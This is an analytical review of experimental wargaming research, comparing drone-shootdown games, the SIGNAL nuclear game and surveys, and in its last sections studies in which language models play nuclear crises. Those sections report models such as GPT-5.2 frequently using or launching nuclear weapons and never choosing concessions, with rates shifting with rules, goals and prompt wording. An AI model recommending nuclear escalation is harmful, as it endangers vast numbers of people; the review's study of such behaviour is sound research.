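Lin-Greenberg (2022) used random assignment on a much smaller scale in *Wargame of Drones*. In autumn 2017, at Harvard and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, 28 people with military experience formed seven teams, each playing a planning cell at a US air operations centre. In the scenario, the invented state of Katunia shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over a US ally, and each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response. The aircraft was a Predator drone for four teams and, for the other three, a similar aircraft with a crew of four, all of whom died.

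All three crewed-aircraft teams recommended military strikes, but none of the four drone teams did. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, armed escorts for later flights or a show of force. Notes from the discussions help explain the difference. One officer who had lost a drone joked, "Where do you bury the survivors?" An Army colonel on another team said that "the gloves are off".

Lin-Greenberg says that seven games are too few for statistical inference and reads them as a structured comparison, as a historian might compare seven well-matched crises. This slightly understates what seven games can show. If the type of aircraft had made no difference and three teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, random assignment would have put exactly those three in the crewed-aircraft group only once in 35 times, a p-value of about 0.03. Seven games can reveal a very large effect, but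 they provide little information about its size. Zero strike recommendations in four games is compatible with a true rate of up to 60 percent, and three in three games with a rate as low as 29 percent.

The discussions are more valuable, partly because they contradicted some of Lin-Greenberg's expectations. He had predicted that teams would worry little about looking weak after losing a drone, but three of the four did worry. On one crewed-aircraft team, an officer wanted to move forces into position and hold fire, but his teammates overruled him and chose to strike a single missile site from friendly airspace. The cyber games provide less of this evidence. Schneider told The Record that they yield little good data on what players say at the table.

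The games do not show whether the teams reacted to the kind of aircraft or to the four deaths. Lin-Greenberg partly separated the two in a survey experiment with 158 US military officers, which varied whether the pilot of the crewed aircraft died, was captured or was rescued. Officers chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited air strike. On average, they preferred a milder response to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived. The two results together are more convincing than either alone because the methods have different weaknesses, though both used American military personnel and invented crises. Milder retaliation may not make crises safer overall. Lin-Greenberg reports that players in another of his games were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones, which could lead to more incidents.

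### Iran, June 2019

*Game of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2019) reported the first results in January 2019. That June, Iran shot down a US Navy drone, and the United States responded with a cyber attack instead of an air strike. President Trump stressed that nobody had been aboard and said that a crew "would have made a big, big difference". Teams in the games had made the same choice for much the same reasons. In one respect, the real case was a harder test, because the Navy drone cost $130 million and the Predator in the games cost about $4 million.

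But the match was not perfect, because none of the drone teams had recommended a strike, whereas the real government came close to carrying one out. Trump said on Twitter the next day that he had called off strikes on three sites ten minutes before they were due, after hearing that about 150 people might die. The government's restraint seems to have depended on the expected Iranian deaths and Trump's judgement, as well as on the aircraft having no crew.

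A single case also lacks a control group, so nobody can know what Trump would have done if Iran had killed an American crew that week. Evidence from other cases is mixed. Russia took no visible action when Turkey shot down one of its drones in October 2015, but it bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria after losing a crewed jet a month later. This fits the theory, though Lin-Greenberg opens the 2022 article with that contrast, so it may have helped to inspire the theory. However, when North Korea shot down a crewed American reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing 31 people, the United States sent a large naval force to the region but never struck.

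## How results change with the players and the method

Lin-Greenberg's survey of officers produced broadly the same results as his drone games. Reddie and Goldblum (2023), two researchers at Berkeley, ran a similar check on a much larger scale, and their game and survey produced different results. In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, they asked whether countries become more likely to use nuclear weapons when they own smaller ones. Some strategists think small weapons prevent war by making threats more believable, while others fear they tempt leaders because a small strike seems less terrible than a large one.

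### The same question in a game and a survey

In the online game SIGNAL, three players run invented countries called Green, Purple and Orange. Over five rounds they build towns and bases, trade, make alliances and attack one another, while software applies fixed rules. They score points for infrastructure, resources and keeping their home territory, all relative to the other two players.

Green and Purple have large nuclear weapons, and Orange has none. In 209 control games, Green and Purple had no other nuclear weapons. In 216 treatment games, they also had a low-yield weapon, which destroys one hexagon of the map instead of six, and a weapon whose electromagnetic pulse temporarily disables buildings.

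The parallel survey gave 208 people the same two arsenals. Respondents advised a leader while a rival planned a military base in a nearby country, an unknown attacker launched a cyberattack, and a nuclear threat followed. They could recommend as many responses as they liked.

Reddie and Goldblum's results put the rate of nuclear use in the game at about 73 percent in both the control and treatment groups. They report log-odds, which convert to percentages through the formula p = 1/(1 + e^−x), where x was 0.981 in the control group and 0.021 higher in the treatment group.

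| Outcome | Large weapons only | Smaller weapons as well |
|---|---|---|
| Game: someone used a nuclear weapon | 73% | 73% |
| Game, leaving out the last round | 61% | 66% |
| Survey: respondent recommended nuclear use | 33% | 64% |
| Survey: respondent recommended a large weapon | 33% | 20% |
| Survey: respondent ranked nuclear use first | 9% | 15% |

In the survey, smaller weapons almost doubled the share of people who recommended nuclear use, a much larger increase than chance would explain. In the game, they made no visible difference, and the 95 percent confidence interval for their effect runs from about 8 points lower to 9 points higher. Leaving out the last round, when players don't have to fear retaliation, produces a small increase that could easily be due to chance.

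Reddie and Goldblum also conclude from both methods that small weapons partly replace large ones. The survey supports this, but in the game the use of large weapons fell by only about two points, which could easily be chance. Even in the survey, recommendations of large weapons fell by 13 points while nuclear use as a whole rose by 31, so most of the people who chose only small weapons would probably not have chosen a large one instead.

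The survey's format may have inflated that rise. Treatment respondents were offered three nuclear options and control respondents only one, and people who can tick several boxes are more likely to tick a nuclear option when more are listed. The rankings also suggest this, since the difference in respondents' first choices was much smaller and no longer statistically significant.

### Why the disagreement does not settle which method is better

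The gap between the two results is too large to attribute to chance (p < 0.001), but the methods differed in many ways. Survey respondents gave advice and faced no retaliation, whereas players competed for points against opponents who could retaliate. Either difference might have changed how participants treated small weapons.

Because there are almost no real events to check the game against, Reddie and Goldblum use the survey as a benchmark. This comparison shows whether the game adds anything to a cheaper method, but the survey needs checking just as much. Nuclear use was also far more common in both than it has been in history, which makes it hard to trust either as a forecast.

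SIGNAL's rules are one reason to doubt that small weapons make no difference. Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues (2022) explain in *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* that a nuclear attack costs a player about as much as any other attack. They left out any special penalty so that players could develop their own norms. This avoids pushing players towards restraint, but equal costs aren't neutral either. Nuclear weapons were also the only way to destroy territory permanently. Under these rules, players used nuclear weapons in most games anyway, which left less room for a new weapon to raise the rate of nuclear use.

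*Experimental Wargaming at Sandia National Laboratories* (Reinhardt, Lakkaraju and Armenta, 2023) suggests instead that having nuclear weapons at all may matter more than which kind a player has. The data fit both explanations. A version of SIGNAL in which nuclear use was rare would help separate them.

### What a large online sample gains and loses

Reddie and Goldblum's 425 games were enough to rule out a large effect within SIGNAL, but the 97 teams in the second scenario of the International Crisis Wargame would have been too few to do so. An online game takes about an hour, and the software records every move and message.

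The drawback is that organisers have less control over who plays and how seriously. The organisers recruited partly through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Letchford and colleagues saw some players provoke others for fun or use nuclear weapons at random. If such players start nuclear wars whatever weapons they have, they make any real difference between the groups look smaller. More games of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

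Reddie and Goldblum kept only games that lasted at least three rounds and in which all three players stayed to the end. This is sensible, but it can undo some of the benefit of random assignment. A player who has just lost six hexagons to a nuclear strike may be more likely to quit than one who has lost a single hexagon, and the remaining games would then no longer be a fair comparison.

The sample can also look larger than it is. A second analysis treats the 850 nuclear-armed players as separate observations, but its estimates for overall nuclear use match those for the 425 games to three decimal places. The standard error is smaller by a factor of about 1.41, the square root of two, just as it would be if every game were entered twice, so counting the players separately adds no information about this outcome.

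### Experts and everyone else

How well volunteers can stand in for officials depends partly on how similarly the two groups behave. Reddie and Goldblum cite Joshua Kertzer's *Re-assessing elite–public gaps in political behavior* (2022), which found little quantitative evidence that they behave differently. If this holds for crises, researchers can test many causal claims on people who are easy to recruit. They would still need experts for questions that depend on professional knowledge, such as whether a plan would work.

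Whether students can stand in for officials depends on what a researcher wants to estimate. Officials might be much more cautious than students overall but react to the loss of a drone in the same way. A student sample would then correctly estimate the effect of losing a drone but overestimate the level of violence.

SIGNAL offers only weak evidence on how players' backgrounds affect results. Each additional player with a background in national security raised the odds that someone would use a large nuclear weapon by about 40 percent, but players who said they knew about nuclear issues were somewhat less likely to use nuclear weapons first. Reddie and Goldblum tested dozens of such relationships, so a few would look significant by chance. They reasonably conclude that the differences were negligible.

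But this is a weak test of whether elites are different. Reddie and Goldblum note that the term usually means current or former senior policymakers, and having a job in national security is a much less demanding criterion. SIGNAL also uses invented countries, called Green, Purple and Orange, so expertise on a real country's military, such as Russia's, gives players little advantage.

The influence of personal traits also changed with the method. In the survey, the odds of recommending nuclear use were about a third as high for people aged 30 or over as for younger people, but in the game, age made no clear difference. A researcher who used only a survey to compare older officials with younger students might therefore mistake an effect of age for an effect of experience.

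Seniority may not explain why Pauly's senior officials used nuclear weapons in only two of 26 games, compared with SIGNAL's 73 percent. Those officials also played in teams, without points or an announced last round. Comparing the SIGNAL project's own versions would likewise mix the effect of the players with that of the format. According to Reinhardt and colleagues, anyone could play online, while the board game was for knowledgeable players and a discussion-based version with a control team was for elites. In his slides, *A (Very) Brief Introduction to (War)Gaming*, Reddie still lists whether elites play differently from non-elites as an open question. To answer it, both groups would have to play the same version.

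### Language models as players

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can play far more games than people can. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national security experts in a two-move wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. They differed systematically on the rest, in ways that depended on the model.

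The models' aggressiveness also depended on whether the researchers had them write out a discussion among the players or just state the team's actions. In the written discussions, the simulated players hardly responded to one another. The models also failed to reflect players' backgrounds and preferences, so they could not have replaced people in a comparison of experts and lay people. Newer models have since overtaken these, but the design is still useful because it gave people and models the same crisis.

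In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. The exception must have been a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself, in which neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. No model chose any of the eight available concessions.

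Payne takes this as evidence that the nuclear taboo does little to restrain these models. But the rules rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, so a concession usually meant losing territory. Enough territory won the game. Threats of strategic nuclear attack counted in full only after one side had used a tactical weapon. The models were not shown the numerical values assigned to the actions, but they could see who was gaining territory and learn from it.

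Some scenarios put even more pressure on the players. In one, both sides read that the enemy was about to launch and that "Success requires decisive nuclear action". The software also made some actions more extreme at random, to imitate accidents. Two of the three all-out nuclear attacks happened because the software changed less extreme actions that GPT-5.2 had chosen. The 95 percent probably also includes some accidents.

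Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons. It used them in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. But the games with deadlines also had different stories, some about national survival, and Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

Panda and Reddie (2026) rightly object in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* that games between models provide data about models, not about the people who would fight a war. A model's choice is evidence of what a president would choose only if someone has shown that the two behave alike, and *Human vs. Machine* gives little reason to assume they do. Panda and Reddie think models are better used to write scenarios, help referees and analyse transcripts.

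They also think it unsurprising that models escalate, because the models learned from a literature full of threats and resolve. Governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public and tend to keep their doubts to private meetings. A 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues offers some indirect support. The model that escalated most was GPT-4-Base, the only one of the five not later trained on human feedback. But that is a single model, and it differed from the others in more than its exposure to nuclear strategy.

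### Objectives and menus

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suggest that the game may be responsible for the escalation instead. The two analysts, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had unnamed models play Red and Blue, two nuclear powers with a border dispute. When the players set their own aims, they avoided war, even after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts then told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the conflict turned nuclear.

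League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so luck could explain some of the change. Their games also differed from Payne's because players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. League and Dawson say they don't know which difference mattered.

Other researchers later used GPT-5.2 in different designs, rather than repeating Payne's game with one rule changed. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models for one decision on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 was a nuclear launch. Touchent told them in the prompt that their leadership expected them to win and that the enemy could not retaliate. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 76 escalation scenarios with five possible answers and no score to maximise.

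| Design | What GPT-5.2 chose |
|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Tactical nuclear use in 1 of 6 games |
| Payne, deadline | Tactical nuclear use in 8 of 8 games |
| Touchent | Nuclear launch in 93–100% of runs, depending on scenario and language |
| Jensen and colleagues | Nuclear use in at most 1.9% of answers |

The same model looks almost pacifist in one test and almost certain to launch in another. The tests differ in many ways, so the gap cannot be attributed to objectives alone. Still, the table shows that a single figure such as 95 percent does not describe a fixed trait of the model.

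Objectives can't be the whole explanation either. Touchent gave every model the same goal and menu of options, yet the models behaved very differently. When their side was already winning and the prompt was in English, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched, Claude Haiku 4.5 launched in 7 percent of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 40 percent, Gemini Pro 3.1 in 53 percent and Gemini Flash 3 in 79 percent. GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 always launched.

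Small changes of wording mattered as well. Claude Sonnet's rate fell from 40 percent to zero when Touchent asked the same question in Japanese. It rose to 93 percent when he asked in English and told the model to write out all its analysis in English. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) partly repeated the study by Rivera and colleagues with a small model, Mistral-7B. They added fewer than 50 words telling it to think about de-escalation, which cut its average escalation score by 57 percent. They take this as a reason not to restrict such models yet. But the model was partly following an instruction, and the study did not measure whether the simulated countries still achieved their aims.

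Repeating a question does not remove these problems. Jensen and colleagues collected about 380,000 answers but treat each scenario as the unit of analysis, because answers to the same scenario are related. Five runs of the same escalation prompt all gave the same answer only 43 percent of the time.

League and Dawson propose a direct test using one model and one scenario. The runs would vary in whether the model has a set goal and whether it chooses moves from a menu or writes its own. They expect to need a few hundred runs. With 200 runs, half with a goal and half without, researchers would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect of a goal that raised nuclear use from 40 to 60 percent.

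Human games need the same test. All SIGNAL players had the same three scored goals, so we can't tell how much of the 73 percent reflects the players and how much reflects the scoring. Random assignment keeps the goals from favouring one group, but they could still push both groups towards nuclear use and hide a weapon's effect. The menu of options can have a similar influence, as the survey's extra nuclear options and the International Crisis Wargame's list of sixteen actions suggest.

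Reddie and Goldblum ask whether different win conditions would change their results. They could test this by scoring half the games as before and giving players in the other half only a country to govern, using both arsenals in each half. Matching the precision of the original 425 games would take roughly 1,700, because detecting a change in a weapon's effect takes about four times as many games as detecting an effect of the same size.
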